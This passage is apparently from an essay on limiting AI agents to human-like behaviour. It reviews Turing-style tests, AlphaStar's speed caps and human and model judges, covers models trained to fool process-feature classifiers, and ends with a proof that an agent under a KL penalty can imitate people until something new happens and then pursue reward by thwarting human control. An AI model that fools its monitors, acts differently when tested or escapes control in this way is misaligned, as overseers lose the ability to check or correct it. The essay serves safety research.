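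Two years later, Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023), in *Navigates Like Me*, built an agent that passed. They first watched the old agents for behavior that might reveal they weren't human, and noticed that the agents swung the camera wildly or turned suddenly, often ran into walls, and sometimes moved more slowly than expected.

The new agent was the hybrid agent with a penalty for each habit. It still received 1 point for reaching the target, but it now lost 0.05 points for hitting a wall and 0.01 for a step that covered too little ground. It was also penalized for turning the camera too sharply. The researchers gave it finer steering as well, with six possible turning angles in each direction instead of three. They called it the "reward-shaping" agent, after the practice of adding terms to a reward to guide an agent's behavior.

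Everything else stayed the same, including the goal. The new agent was no more skilled than the two old ones, since all three took about 60 steps, or 12 seconds of play, to reach the target. None of them had any human data. The designers of the new agent had looked for behavior that seemed wrong and discouraged it.

This time the judges were paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each watched six pairs of videos, with each pair showing a person and an agent heading for the same target, and chose the one that navigated "more like a human would in the real world". They explained each choice and rated their uncertainty from 1 (extremely certain) to 5 (extremely uncertain). The researchers never told them which videos showed people, so they couldn't learn from their mistakes.

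| Agent | Judges | Median accuracy | Median uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic | 50 | 0.83 | 2.17 |
| Hybrid | 50 | 0.83 | 1.92 |
| Reward-shaping | 92 | 0.50 | 2.17 |

A typical judge was right about five pairs out of six with the old agents and three out of six with the new reward-shaping agent, which is what guessing would give. Milani and colleagues counted an agent as passing if the 95% confidence interval for the median accuracy included 0.5. Only the reward-shaping agent passed. It also passed all 100 checks that each used a random sample of 50 of its 92 judges.

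Everyone who judged a given agent saw the same six pairs of videos, so having many judges doesn't make the result broader. The study provides good evidence that people couldn't tell those six recordings from human ones, but much less evidence about what else the agent might do. If an agent behaves bizarrely in one run out of 50, there is about an 89% chance that six randomly chosen recordings will show none of this behavior. A test of this size can detect a habit, like bumping into walls, but it will usually miss the rare, extreme behavior that a human-likeness limit is meant to prevent.

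### What the judges were looking for

The judges' explanations help show why such small changes were enough. *How Humans Perceive Human-like Behavior in Video Game Navigation* (Zuniga, Milani and colleagues, 2022) had already studied hundreds of online judgments of an agent that passed, to find out which characteristics people associate with human players. Milani and colleagues built on that work to sort 395 explanations by the reasons the judges gave.

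Judges most often cited smoothness of movement, which made up about 40% of the reasons for thinking a character human-like and about 49% of the reasons for thinking it was not. They also looked for signs that the character knew where it was going and was aware of its surroundings, such as keeping to a path or collecting useful items. Some mentioned collisions, compared the character's movements with how they play themselves, or said their judgment was just a feeling.

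Judges gave these reasons in similar proportions whether they had watched the hybrid agent or the reward-shaping agent. They kept looking for the jerkier character even when the designers had already dealt with the jerkiness. Relying on a few familiar cues makes a judge easier to fool, because a designer can find out what the cues are and train the agent accordingly. Milani and colleagues recommend that game developers do this to make their characters convincing. An agent under pressure to pass as human could also discover the cues by trial and error.

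People also disagree about which behaviors look human. The reward-shaping agent received a penalty for hitting walls, but the UT^2 team let their bot bump into walls while exploring because people often do. One of Milani and colleagues' judges took a brief bump as a sign that a human player had looked away for a moment.

Judges disagreed about whether smooth movement was a sign of a human or a machine. Those who were right more than 80% of the time mentioned smoothness about as often as the rest, but they more often took it as a sign of a human, while less accurate judges more often took it as a sign of a machine. Milani and colleagues think that the less accurate judges expected an AI to navigate perfectly, and that people's beliefs about AI affected their accuracy more than their knowledge of games did. This is plausible, but the two groups had not watched the same agents. The accurate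 judges were more likely to have seen the old hybrid agent, which did move jerkily, so some of the difference may come from the agents rather than the judges' beliefs.

Neither familiarity with action games nor familiarity with this particular game predicted a judge's accuracy for any of the three agents. Earlier studies in other settings had found that knowing the subject helps. Milani and colleagues suspect that running from place to place is too ordinary for expertise to matter, and they expect experience to matter more in the full game, which includes fighting and tactics.

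Judges' confidence did not reliably indicate their accuracy either. Their median confidence rating was 2.17, close to "somewhat certain", for both the reward-shaping agent and the symbolic agent, although they were guessing about the first and usually right about the second. The symbolic agent's videos were short, averaging 8.3 seconds against 15.3 for the hybrid agent, which may have made judges less sure than they should have been. Still, a supervisor who relied on judges to report uncertainty would have had no warning that the reward-shaping agent was fooling them.

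The judges disagreed about whether to compare the character to a person in the real world or to a person playing a video game. One ruled out a character because a real person who jumped down that far would be badly hurt, while the judge who noticed the bump was thinking of somebody at a keyboard. Milani and colleagues checked 53 explanations and found that 11 were clearly about playing a video game, only two were clearly about moving in the real world, and the other 40 were unclear, even though the question had specified the real world. The difference matters because experienced players often run sideways to dodge enemies, which would look very odd on a sidewalk. Anyone setting a human-likeness limit has to tell the judge which humans to use as the standard and what those humans are doing.

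None of this tested whether people would notice an inhuman goal. Every character in the videos was running to a target the researchers had chosen, and the agent that passed had the same goal as the agents that failed, so the judges were responding to style of movement. An agent with a harmful purpose could move just as smoothly, and nothing in the judges' explanations suggests that they would have caught it.

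These judges also could only watch. Milani and colleagues suggest that a judge might learn more by interfering, for instance by blocking the agent's path to see how it reacts. Devlin and colleagues make a similar point about automated judges, citing earlier work in which a discriminator did better when it could interact with the system it was judging. Judges in the BotPrize could interact freely with the players they were assessing, but they had to do so while being shot at.

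### AlphaStar and the limits of counting

A human-likeness limit can also hold the agent to a number taken from human play instead of using a judge. Google's AI laboratory DeepMind tried this with AlphaStar, an agent for the strategy game StarCraft II. Players build an economy and an army while commanding many units in real time, so speed is a great advantage. Some bots take tens of thousands of actions per minute and move every soldier separately, which no person can do.

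DeepMind wanted AlphaStar to win by playing well, so it capped the agent's speed using statistics from human players. The caps were 600 actions per minute over any five seconds, 400 over 15 seconds, 320 over 30 seconds and 300 over a full minute. AlphaStar also first learned by imitating recorded human games, then improved by playing against other versions of itself.

In December 2018 AlphaStar beat two professionals, TLO and MaNa, five games to none in each match. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) reported that the agent averaged 277 actions per minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. DeepMind took this as a sign that the agent had won through better decisions rather than faster clicking. MaNa was struck by AlphaStar's "very human style of gameplay".

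Five days after publishing these figures, DeepMind clarified that rapid-fire keys had inflated TLO's number and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

*The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) examines what each player was doing during its fastest bursts of actions. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar was slower on average (180 actions per minute to MaNa's 270) and in its fastest five seconds (495 to 615). But MaNa's fastest burst came early in the game, when he was switching back and forth between his workers and his main building without giving them any orders, perhaps to warm up his fingers. AlphaStar's came in the middle of a battle, when it was steering units around danger, picking off the weakest enemies and lifting others off the ground with special abilities. It seemed to act fastest when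 its actions would do the most damage.

Korzekwa went through AlphaStar's games against MaNa and 15 more between professionals to see whether people ever fight at that speed. In combat, the professionals usually peaked at around 200 to 350 actions per minute. Some peaks were higher, but they included repeated clicks or orders to build new units, which a player can give by holding down a key. Korzekwa could not confidently say that anyone had exceeded 400 to 450 without them. AlphaStar averaged more than 500 for over five seconds on six occasions, with perfect accuracy and no wasted clicks.

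Korzekwa concludes that AlphaStar's speed probably won it the games, but cautions that this is harder to establish than many of DeepMind's critics assumed. The cap, however, clearly failed to keep the agent within human limits. It counted all actions alike, so DeepMind's figures from human play included many needless actions, while AlphaStar could use the same allowance entirely on precise commands. Its low average hid this, much as a low KL divergence can hide a rare but extreme departure from human behavior.

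DeepMind later tightened the rule. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues limited AlphaStar to 22 non-duplicate actions in any five seconds, or 264 per minute. That is less than half the rate the old five-second cap allowed, although the two rules count actions slightly differently. The agent also had to move a camera around the map, as people do, whereas the version that won in December could see every visible unit at once. A professional player approved the new conditions. AlphaStar still reached a rating above 99.8% of ranked human players.

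In smaller experiments, Vinyals and colleagues found that substantially cutting the number of actions the agent was allowed made it much weaker. To their surprise, raising the number also made it weaker. They suggest that an agent allowed more actions may focus on perfecting its control of individual units at the expense of learning a variety of strategies.

Even under the new rule, AlphaStar's actions were not equivalent to a person's. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the two are hard to compare, because a computer can precisely carry out quite different actions one straight after another. AlphaStar could also select groups of units anywhere on the map more flexibly than a human player can, and place commands outside its camera's view more accurately.

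AlphaStar doesn't seem to have exploited these last two advantages, and Vinyals and colleagues credit the human games it learned from. A KL penalty kept its play close to its original imitation of those games throughout its later training. People don't play in ways that depend on abilities they lack, so AlphaStar had little tendency to do so either, even where DeepMind had no rule against it.

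## How people and tests tell language models from humans

A judge chatting with a language model has only its words to go on, without the movements a judge can watch in a game character. In Alan Turing's original test, from 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time. Both try to convince the judge that they are human, and the judge has to pick the person. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran this test with 284 people, who were either psychology students at UC San Diego or paid workers from the online platform Prolific.

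Each participant spent four rounds as the judge and four as the human contestant. The judge saw the two conversations side by side for up to five minutes, then chose which contestant was human. The machines waited briefly before each reply, and longer for longer messages. Three were modern language models: OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, and Meta's LLaMA-3.1-405B. The fourth was ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that uses simple rules to turn a user's keywords into replies. In some games the researchers gave GPT-4.5 or LLaMA a persona, or character to play. The table shows how often judges picked the machine as the human.

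| Machine | Student judges | Prolific judges | All judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMA with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMA without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

If a machine behaved exactly like the human contestants, judges would pick it as the human about 50% of the time. They picked GPT-4.5 with a persona over real people nearly three times out of four. Like the winning bots in the BotPrize, it was highly plausible as a human but did not match the people it was compared with.

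Jones and Bergen point out that judges can only compare a contestant with their own ideas of what people and AI are like. A machine can therefore beat real people by fitting the judges' idea of a person better, or by not fitting their idea of an AI. Many of the judges who picked ELIZA as the human, for example, did so because it seemed sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect of an AI.

### What the persona changed

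Even without a persona, the models had instructions to convince the judge that they were human, along with recent news and details of the game that a human contestant would know. With the persona, they also played an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. This doubled GPT-4.5's success rate without making the model more knowledgeable or better at reasoning.

The researchers chose this persona after it did best in a preliminary study of five prompts and seven models. In effect, they had already run a small search for what satisfied human judges. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggests that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out for themselves how to do it. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may need less help.

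Judges made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humor or experiences in 50%. Turing had in mind questions about things like chess and arithmetic, but only 12% of games included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning. When judges explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned the contestant's style of language (27% of reasons) or the flow of the conversation (23%), and many could cite only a gut feeling.

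Judges were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or tried a well-known trick for overriding a chatbot's instructions, though Jones and Bergen can't tell whether these tactics helped or better judges happened to use them. Questions about the weather were among the least useful, as were questions about human experiences such as falling in love, which models have read a great deal about.

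The students were somewhat better judges than the Prolific workers, perhaps because they could ask fellow students about campus life. They still picked GPT-4.5 with a persona over a fellow student as the human more than two thirds of the time.

### Longer games and better incentives

Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, argue that the five-minute test was too easy for machines to pass. The typical conversation had only about eight messages, judges earned nothing extra for being right, and about a quarter of verdicts on ELIZA were wrong. They also argue that if a machine outscores people, the experiment must be faulty, because the best possible imitation should only tie. A perfect imitation would only tie, but a machine can outscore people in a properly run experiment if judges have the wrong idea of what people are like.

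Rahimov and colleagues compared two versions of the test. In the simple version, a judge chatted for two minutes with one partner, which was always an AI. In the enhanced version, the judge had five minutes with a person and an AI side by side, and both the judge and the person received a bonus if the judge was right. An off-the-shelf language model passed the simple test and failed the enhanced one. The enhanced test changed several things, so the result doesn't show which change mattered.

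Judges did well in two other studies. In one, which had no time limit, they identified GPT-4 Turbo as the machine 97% of the time. In the other, where conversations lasted about seven minutes, they identified ChatGPT-4 in nine games out of ten.

More time alone does not seem to be enough for judges to tell models from humans. Jones and Bergen recruited 205 more people for games that always lasted 15 minutes, with nearly three times as many messages. Judges mistook GPT-5, given the same persona, for the human 59% of the time and LLaMA 56% of the time, while ELIZA's rate fell to 17%. The persona may explain much of the difference between these results and those in which judges did better, since even in five-minute games judges caught GPT-4o, which had no persona, 79% of the time. Jones and Bergen suggest that paying judges for accuracy, recruiting specialists or letting judges practice with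 feedback might help, but they have not yet tried any of these.

### Judges who only read

People who supervise AI agents often read a record of what an agent did instead of questioning it. Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) tested how much this matters in *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*. They took 500 transcripts from an earlier Turing test, in which each judge had talked to a single contestant, and asked 109 students to read 50 each.

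The original judges were right 64.8% of the time, but the readers were right only 48.6% of the time. The readers judged the most successful version of GPT-4 to be human 78% of the time, and real people only 58% of the time. The two groups came from different populations, which may account for some of the gap. But the readers correctly identified ELIZA as a machine 85% of the time, so they were evidently paying attention.

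Readers did worse with longer transcripts. Rathi and colleagues think this is because the original judges could end a conversation as soon as they felt sure, so the short transcripts often contained something revealing. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), readers comparing real online group discussions with simulated ones picked the real one 61% of the time, and the length of the discussion made no significant difference to their accuracy. A long transcript doesn't help readers much unless it contains the right evidence, and they can't ask questions to get more.

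### Passing as one particular person

The copycat agent is supposed to do what its own user would do, which is a stricter standard than doing what some person might do. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this kind, the Personal Imitation Game. A judge chats with two players, one a particular friend and the other imitating that friend, and has to decide which is the friend.

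The experiment began with ten groups of three people who knew each other well. The players spent up to ten minutes discussing an imaginary emergency, such as a baby elephant stuck on the roof of a skyscraper. The rules banned unrelated personal questions, because the answers would have revealed the real friend at once. The judges picked the right friend in 17 of 30 rounds (57%), which is not reliably better than guessing.

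The researchers then built an AI to impersonate one of the authors. They gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro his results on a personality test, notes on his writing style and a short autobiography. It could also search 434,085 messages from about a decade of his conversations. Twenty of his friends played against it without knowing an AI was involved. Judges chose the AI over a friend pretending to be the author in seven of ten rounds, and chose the author over the AI in 13 of 20. Neither result differs reliably from chance, so it isn't clear whether the AI is better than a friend at passing for the author or less convincing than the author himself.

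Several judges commented that the imitation was overdone, with too many emojis and a repeated catchphrase. One called the other player incompetent, got no response, and found this suspicious because the author would have pushed back. But when the researchers asked at the end whether any player might have been an AI, only six of the 20 friends said they had suspected it. The others apparently attributed any oddities to a human impersonator.

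A limit based on one person's behavior would be hard to enforce if that person's friends can barely tell him from somebody else in a ten-minute chat. The rules made telling people apart harder than it is in ordinary life, where a friend could ask about last weekend. Wellyanto and colleagues also cite a similar test in which AI imitations of one individual failed with acquaintances but did far better with strangers. How well a judge knows a particular user therefore matters a great deal in deciding what that user would do.

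### Judges who know how AI writes

Most people do no better with finished writing than with conversation. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 participants judged self-descriptions with 50% to 52% accuracy, and another study in which training raised accuracy only to about 55%. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 people rated news texts, and their ratings of human and AI writing were nearly the same. After about 30 texts, their accuracy declined and they increasingly called everything fake, which may be a problem for any plan that depends on people reviewing an agent's work all day.

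Knowing a subject doesn't help people much in telling AI writing about it from human writing. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, covers studies in which running coaches often couldn't tell AI training plans from human ones and spine surgeons couldn't tell whether a person or AI had written application essays in their field. University lecturers recognized 57% of AI-written academic texts and 64% of human ones.

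People who know how AI writes are much better at recognizing its text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired nine people to judge nonfiction articles of under 1,000 words. Half were from publications such as the *New York Times*, and a language model had written the other half from the same headlines. The four judges who rarely used AI or didn't use it for writing labeled 57% of the AI articles as AI-written, but also 52% of the human ones, and they rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5.

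The other five often used AI to write or edit. On the same articles, they caught 93% of the AI texts and wrongly flagged about 4% of the human ones, without training or feedback on their mistakes. In a set of 300 articles that included text from several models, the majority vote of the five was wrong only once. It was right even about articles that the researchers had told a model to disguise.

A single expert could still fail badly. One of the five caught every article by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 17% of those by OpenAI's newer o1-pro and none of its disguised ones. This judge relied too much on informality as a sign of a human author. The majority vote was reliable because the judges had different habits, so three of them were rarely wrong about the same article.

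Jones and Bergen, by contrast, found no consistent relationship between judges' accuracy and how often they used chatbots or how much they knew about language models. The two results are compatible because using a chatbot often differs from editing its prose, and an article of several hundred words contains far more evidence than a few chat messages. Russell and colleagues also didn't choose their experts at random. After one person did nearly perfectly, they looked for others with a similar background.

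The experts' skill at spotting AI writing may be less useful than it seems for enforcing a human-likeness limit. They recognized AI writing in ordinary articles by its vocabulary, formulaic structure and lack of originality. If they enforced the limit, they would reject almost everything a model wrote, however harmless. A model could also satisfy them by improving its prose without changing its goals.

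### Language models as judges

Panels of experts are too expensive to check everything an agent writes, so a practical judge would probably be another model. In 2024 this looked unworkable. Rathi and colleagues found that GPT-4, reading the same transcripts as the students, was right only 36% of the time. It judged the best GPT-4 contestant to be human 71% of the time, and real people only 35%.

Models have since become much better at telling models from humans. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) gave newer models 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's experiment and asked which conversation in each pair was between two humans. The original judges had been right in 55% of these games. Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 78%, GPT-5.5 in 76% and GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI text, in 89%. Some of this success may come from the new judges being more recent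 than the models they judged, since the judges' training could have included text that those older models wrote.

But the persona made the new judges less accurate too. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 96% of the time when the contestant had no persona and 59% when it had one. GPT-5.5 fell from 93% to 58%, and the human judges from 69% to 40%. GPTZero's accuracy held steady. According to Hager and colleagues, it relies on the probability a language model assigns to each successive piece of text, so it can detect a model even when it is playing a convincing character.

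GPTZero had a different weakness, ELIZA, which produces sentences by fixed rules and doesn't write like a modern language model. GPTZero was right about ELIZA only 59% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 recognized it every time. A judge that relies on meaning and one that relies on word statistics can therefore fail on different agents, so using both would make an agent harder to disguise. Hager and colleagues suggest testing such combinations.

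Judges will probably keep improving as models do, but the agents they have to catch are improving too. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that the best closed models can now match specialized detectors at telling human writing from AI writing. Across 61 models, accuracy at this task had a correlation of 0.94 with general ability.

### The same score by a different process

Besides finished products such as conversations and articles, a judge can look at process features, which measure how somebody did a task rather than how well. *Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (Rmus, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) tests whether these features are better than results at telling humans from machines.

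One of the study's examples is the CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots by asking visitors to select, say, all the pictures that contain a certain object. The AI agents solved these puzzles about as well as people did. But they moved between the rows and columns of pictures in a different order as they clicked, and this was enough to distinguish them from people.

The full study used 30 short tasks, most of them classic psychology experiments on memory, perception, planning and decision-making. The researchers collected results from 97 people and from 150 runs by AI agents, 50 each for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each task they recorded a score and several process features that psychologists already used. In a gambling task, they measured how often a player repeated a choice after winning and switched after losing. In memory tasks, they recorded which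 items a player forgot and which they put in the wrong order.

They then trained one set of classifiers to tell people from agents by process features and another to do so by scores alone. They compared the two sets by AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a classifier rates a randomly chosen human as more likely to be human than a randomly chosen agent. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Jones and Bergen's judges faced nearly the same choice, since they also had to pick the human out of a pair.

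| Tasks | AUC from scores alone | AUC from process features |
|---|---|---|
| 13 where people and agents scored about the same | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| 17 where their scores differed | 0.80 | 0.87 |

On the 13 tasks where agents' and humans' scores matched, a classifier given only the scores would correctly identify the human in 55 of 100 human-agent pairs, while one given the process would do so in 88. An agent can therefore pass as human to a judge who sees only its results while working in a way that people don't. The process features distinguished agents from humans equally well whether or not the scores matched, so agents that performed at a human level did not work any more like humans.

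Some of the difference may come from the study's setup. An agent received a screenshot and replied with coordinates or a choice, and separate software then clicked or typed. Measures such as the smoothness of the cursor's path may therefore reflect that software more than the agent's reasoning. The instructions also differed. In a task about choosing between money now and more money later, people read that there was no right answer and they should choose whichever they preferred, while the agents had to reason about the tradeoff. The example prompts that Rmus and colleagues give don't tell agents to do the task as a person would. Three of the four authors also work for Proof of Human, a company that presumably has an interest in tests like these.

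The study shows that a judge can learn very little from a good result about how an agent got it. This matters if the limit is meant to exclude inhuman strategies, though an inhuman process isn't necessarily dangerous. A pocket calculator, for example, is harmless even though it adds numbers in a way no person does.

### Questions that people get wrong

In *Just Be Human*, Dgani, Geva and Goldstein (2026) found that a few multiple-choice and estimation questions can be even more revealing. They used 11 questions from research on cognitive biases, the systematic ways in which human judgment departs from logic or probability. In one, respondents read that the number 65 came up in a random draw and then estimate what percentage of African countries are in the United Nations. Psychologists use it to measure anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to influence an estimate. In another, respondents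 work out how many different two-person committees a group of ten could form. The correct answer is 45, but respondents can pass for human whether or not they get it right, as long as their pattern of answers resembles the patterns that people produce.

The researchers collected answers from 914 people on Prolific, 12 language models ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-6 Astra, and a system that another researcher had designed to impersonate people in online surveys. To check whether their classifier could recognize unfamiliar models, they repeatedly trained it on all but one of the 13 AI systems and tested it on the one left out.

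The classifier's average AUC was 0.993, and its AUC for the survey impersonator was 0.983. It used only the answers, with no timing data, and did almost exactly as well with the three most useful questions as with all 11. This simple statistical model did nearly perfectly because it had a record of how hundreds of people actually answer the questions. A judge who makes small talk for five minutes relies on a personal idea of what people are like and can do worse than chance against a good imitation.

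The comparison isn't quite fair to the human judges, who faced models with a carefully chosen persona. The survey impersonator was designed to pass as human, but its designer published it in 2025, before this test existed, so it couldn't adapt to the classifier. The result is good evidence that today's models do not answer like people by default. It doesn't show how long that would last if developers rewarded a model for passing this test.

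### When the test becomes the target

Rmus and colleagues tried training models to work in a more human way, using three of their tasks that they could present as text. In one, a player repeatedly chooses among four decks of cards with different risks and rewards. In another, the player has to work out a sorting rule that changes without warning. In the third, the player pays to turn over tiles before judging which of two rows has higher values.

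The researchers trained a classifier to tell people from untrained models on these tasks, then counted how often each new model fooled it. GPT-5 fooled it in about 8% of runs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Centaur, a model that other researchers had trained on more than ten million human choices from over 160 psychology experiments, fooled it 44% of the time.

The researchers then trained five open models of various sizes in two ways. The first was ordinary imitation learning from people's individual choices in a task. The second added a penalty whenever the model's process features over a whole run differed from the human average. They tested both kinds of model on the features used in training, on other features of the same task, and on a different task. The table shows the average share of runs that the classifier classified as human.

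| Training | Same features | Other features, same task | Different task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating each choice | 42% | 34% | 17% |
| Imitation plus matching process features | 66% | 39% | 20% |

Training on the process features made the models much better at fooling a judge who looked at those features. Most of the advantage disappeared when the judge looked at other features, and on a different task both kinds of trained model did little better than some of the untrained ones. The models had learned to produce certain measurements on one task without learning to think like a person.

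After training on process features, the largest model fooled the classifier in 90.5% of runs, more than any other model in the study. Yet of the five models trained this way, it was the least like real people, differing from them by an average of 0.40 standard deviations per feature. The smallest model differed by only 0.06 but fooled the classifier less often, in 74% of runs. The classifier had learned to separate people from untrained models, so a model could be classified as human without closely resembling people. On a different task, the largest model passed only 18% of the time.

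These experiments used three simple games and human data from fewer than 100 people. Training on a wide range of tasks might carry over better, and Centaur's results are weak evidence for this. That would help anyone who wants a generally human-like agent, but it would also make agents harder to detect from process features.

Rmus and colleagues suggest generating new tasks continually, so that an agent can't predict which features a judge will examine. This could work well for checking a finished agent, as long as the agent doesn't recognize the test and change its behavior. Using the same tests to enforce a human-likeness limit during training is harder, because an agent learns to pass any test that affects its reward. Developers would have to keep some tests out of training entirely, even when the agent fails them.

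## New situations and long sequences of actions

A developer can limit how far an agent strays from an imitator instead of relying on a judge. The guarantees for this approach are strongest for a single choice in a familiar situation. But working agents make thousands of choices and eventually face situations that no recording covers.

### How the limit weakens over many steps

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 can make an action at most ten times as likely as it was for the imitator. If an agent quantilizes separately at each step of a four-step task, these factors multiply, and a particular sequence of actions can become 10,000 times as likely. If people would carry out a harmful sequence once in a million tasks, the agent might do so once in 100.

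Each of the four steps can look ordinary. People might take each one about 3% of the time, and the quantilizer would then take it about 32% of the time. The harm comes from the combination, which people almost never produce. Risks that don't depend on earlier steps are less of a problem. If each step has its own separate chance of an accident, the agent's total risk is at most ten times that of people, however many steps there are.

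The agent can avoid the multiplication by choosing among complete plans. If it ranks whole four-step plans and picks one at random from the top 10%, no plan becomes more than ten times as likely, and the agent carries out the harmful one at most once in 100,000 tasks. Carey handles multi-step tasks this way, treating entire policies as the "actions" a quantilizer chooses among.

Limiting the whole plan reduces performance, because a plan in the top tenth overall is much less exceptional than one in which every step is in the top tenth. To keep the total factor down to ten while still choosing step by step, the agent would need a q of about 0.56 at each of four steps, or about 0.98 at each of 100. With q = 0.98, it discards only the worst 2% of its options at each step, so it does little more than imitate. MIRI noted in 2015 that, according to Taylor's analysis, ordinary quantilizers behave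 poorly in repeated games.

KL divergence adds up over steps, so an agent that averages 0.01 nats per word accumulates 1,000 nats over 100,000 words. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to think about the total rather than the amount per word.

A limit on total deviation from human behavior has its own loophole. The agent can imitate humans perfectly for a long time, using none of the deviation it is allowed, and then use all of it at one moment.

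### Mistakes that lead to new situations

An imitator can get into unfamiliar situations by accident, even when it has no score to maximize. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the example of a slightly misaligned grasp, which can leave the robot in a situation that never came up in the demonstrations, where its next action is more likely to be wrong too. An imitator can therefore have a very low error rate on recorded situations and still fail at the whole task.

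Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, recount a result by Ross and Bagnell on how an imitator's mistakes can accumulate. If an imitator makes mistakes at a rate ε in the situations its demonstrator encounters, it may make up to ε × T² mistakes in a task of T steps. If mistakes didn't lead to further mistakes, an imitator that gets one action in 10,000 wrong would make about one mistake in every 100 tasks of 100 steps. The formula allows an average of one mistake per task, because an early mistake can leave the imitator in unfamiliar situations for the rest of the task.

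A better training method reduces this to about ε × T if the imitator can usually recover from a mistake. But *Learning When to Stop* (2026) notes that in the worst case, growth with the square of the task's length is unavoidable, even if the learner can ask the expert what to do.

### What an imitator cannot rule out

An agent trying to raise its score has a reason to seek out situations in which its imitator is unreliable. Cohen and colleagues prove that a KL penalty may do little to prevent this.

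Their proof uses an idealized imitator that makes the best possible use of its data through a method called Solomonoff induction. The imitator considers every computer program that could have produced the recorded human actions. Each program starts with a weight that halves for every extra bit of length, so simple explanations count for more. The imitator then shifts weight toward the programs that predicted the actions well. No real computer can run this method, but it represents extremely careful and open-minded reasoning.

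An agent can match a good imitator of people and still diverge greatly from the people themselves. Suppose people never press a certain button, but the imitator's training doesn't rule it out, so the imitator gives pressing it a probability of 1 in 200. The divergence of the people from the imitator is only 0.005 nats, which makes it an excellent copy by the usual standard of training. An agent that behaves exactly like the imitator has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the people, because the agent sometimes presses a button that they never press.

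The theorem concerns what an agent can do after an event E that has never happened before. Pick any target v below the highest expected score the agent could achieve. Then there is a policy that scores above v and satisfies

KL(agent ‖ imitator) < d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v × p)

Here the divergence covers everything the agent does from then on and is measured in bits (one bit is about 0.69 nats). K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something. U is the agent's score, p is the probability the idealized predictor gave the history so far, and d is a small constant for the code that searches through possible plans.

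Once something new happens, the agent can switch from imitating people to pursuing a nearly maximal score, and the switch adds a fixed amount to its measured difference from the imitator. That amount is small if the score and the event are both simple to describe. It doesn't depend on how long the agent goes on acting afterward, how many human actions the imitator learned from, or how well those humans behaved.

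The proof works by constructing a rival explanation of the human data:

1. Take any program that explains what the humans have done so far.
2. Write a second version that behaves identically until E happens and then does whatever raises the score most.
3. The second version needs only a fixed number of extra bits, so its starting weight is smaller by a fixed factor.
4. Since E has never happened, both versions have made the same predictions, and no amount of data has favored one over the other.
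5. The imitator must therefore still give some probability to the idea that, after E, a person would start maximizing the score. An agent that does so pays only for the improbability of that idea.

If the second version takes 1,000 extra bits, the imitator assigns it an extremely low probability, but acting on it uses only about 690 nats. An agent allowed 0.01 nats per word could accumulate that much in about 70,000 words by imitating people perfectly while it waited for something new to happen.

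The theorem shows that the penalty is too small to rule out such a policy. Whether the policy is dangerous depends on the score. Cohen and colleagues worry about a capable agent that could get nearly maximal reward only by thwarting human control and setting its own reward. A cap on the total penalty would still prevent this if it were lower than the penalty for switching to such a policy, but if the agent ran for a long time, the cap would leave it very little room to improve on the imitator.

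### Why more data helps so slowly

More recordings make the imitator more accurate in situations like the recorded ones. In the theorem, their only effect is that more simple events have already occurred, so the next new event takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues compare the simplest unprecedented event in your past month with the simplest one in your second month of life. The recent one is probably more complicated, but unprecedented events still happen.

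They prove that the complexity of the simplest new event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that keeps increasing without limit. Their proof uses the event "it is now step T". Some enormous numbers have very short descriptions, such as "ten to the power of nine". If the imitator has learned from a million actions, reaching step ten million is a new event with a short description. If it has learned from a billion, a thousand times as many, reaching step ten billion is a new event, and its description is hardly any longer.

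However, the simplest future event may be too far off to matter, since the proof doesn't require it to happen while an agent is in use. The practical reason to worry about novelty comes more from experience. Cohen and colleagues cite the unusual road conditions that self-driving cars keep encountering despite enormous datasets.

Limiting total variation distance, which measures only how much probability the agent moves, works less well than limiting KL divergence, even with a perfect imitator. Cohen and colleagues prove that the only actions to become more likely are those with the highest expected score, since the agent would gain less by moving probability to any other action. If the highest-scoring action is a disaster that people would never cause, the agent will move as much probability to it as the limit allows. A finite limit on KL divergence from the people themselves would rule that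 action out.

### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested the idea on Mixtral 8x7B, an openly available language model. Their agent played a teacher talking to a student. A second model scored how positive the student's replies were, from 0 to 1, and the agent earned reward based on those scores. Mixtral wrote the student's replies and served as the teacher's imitator.

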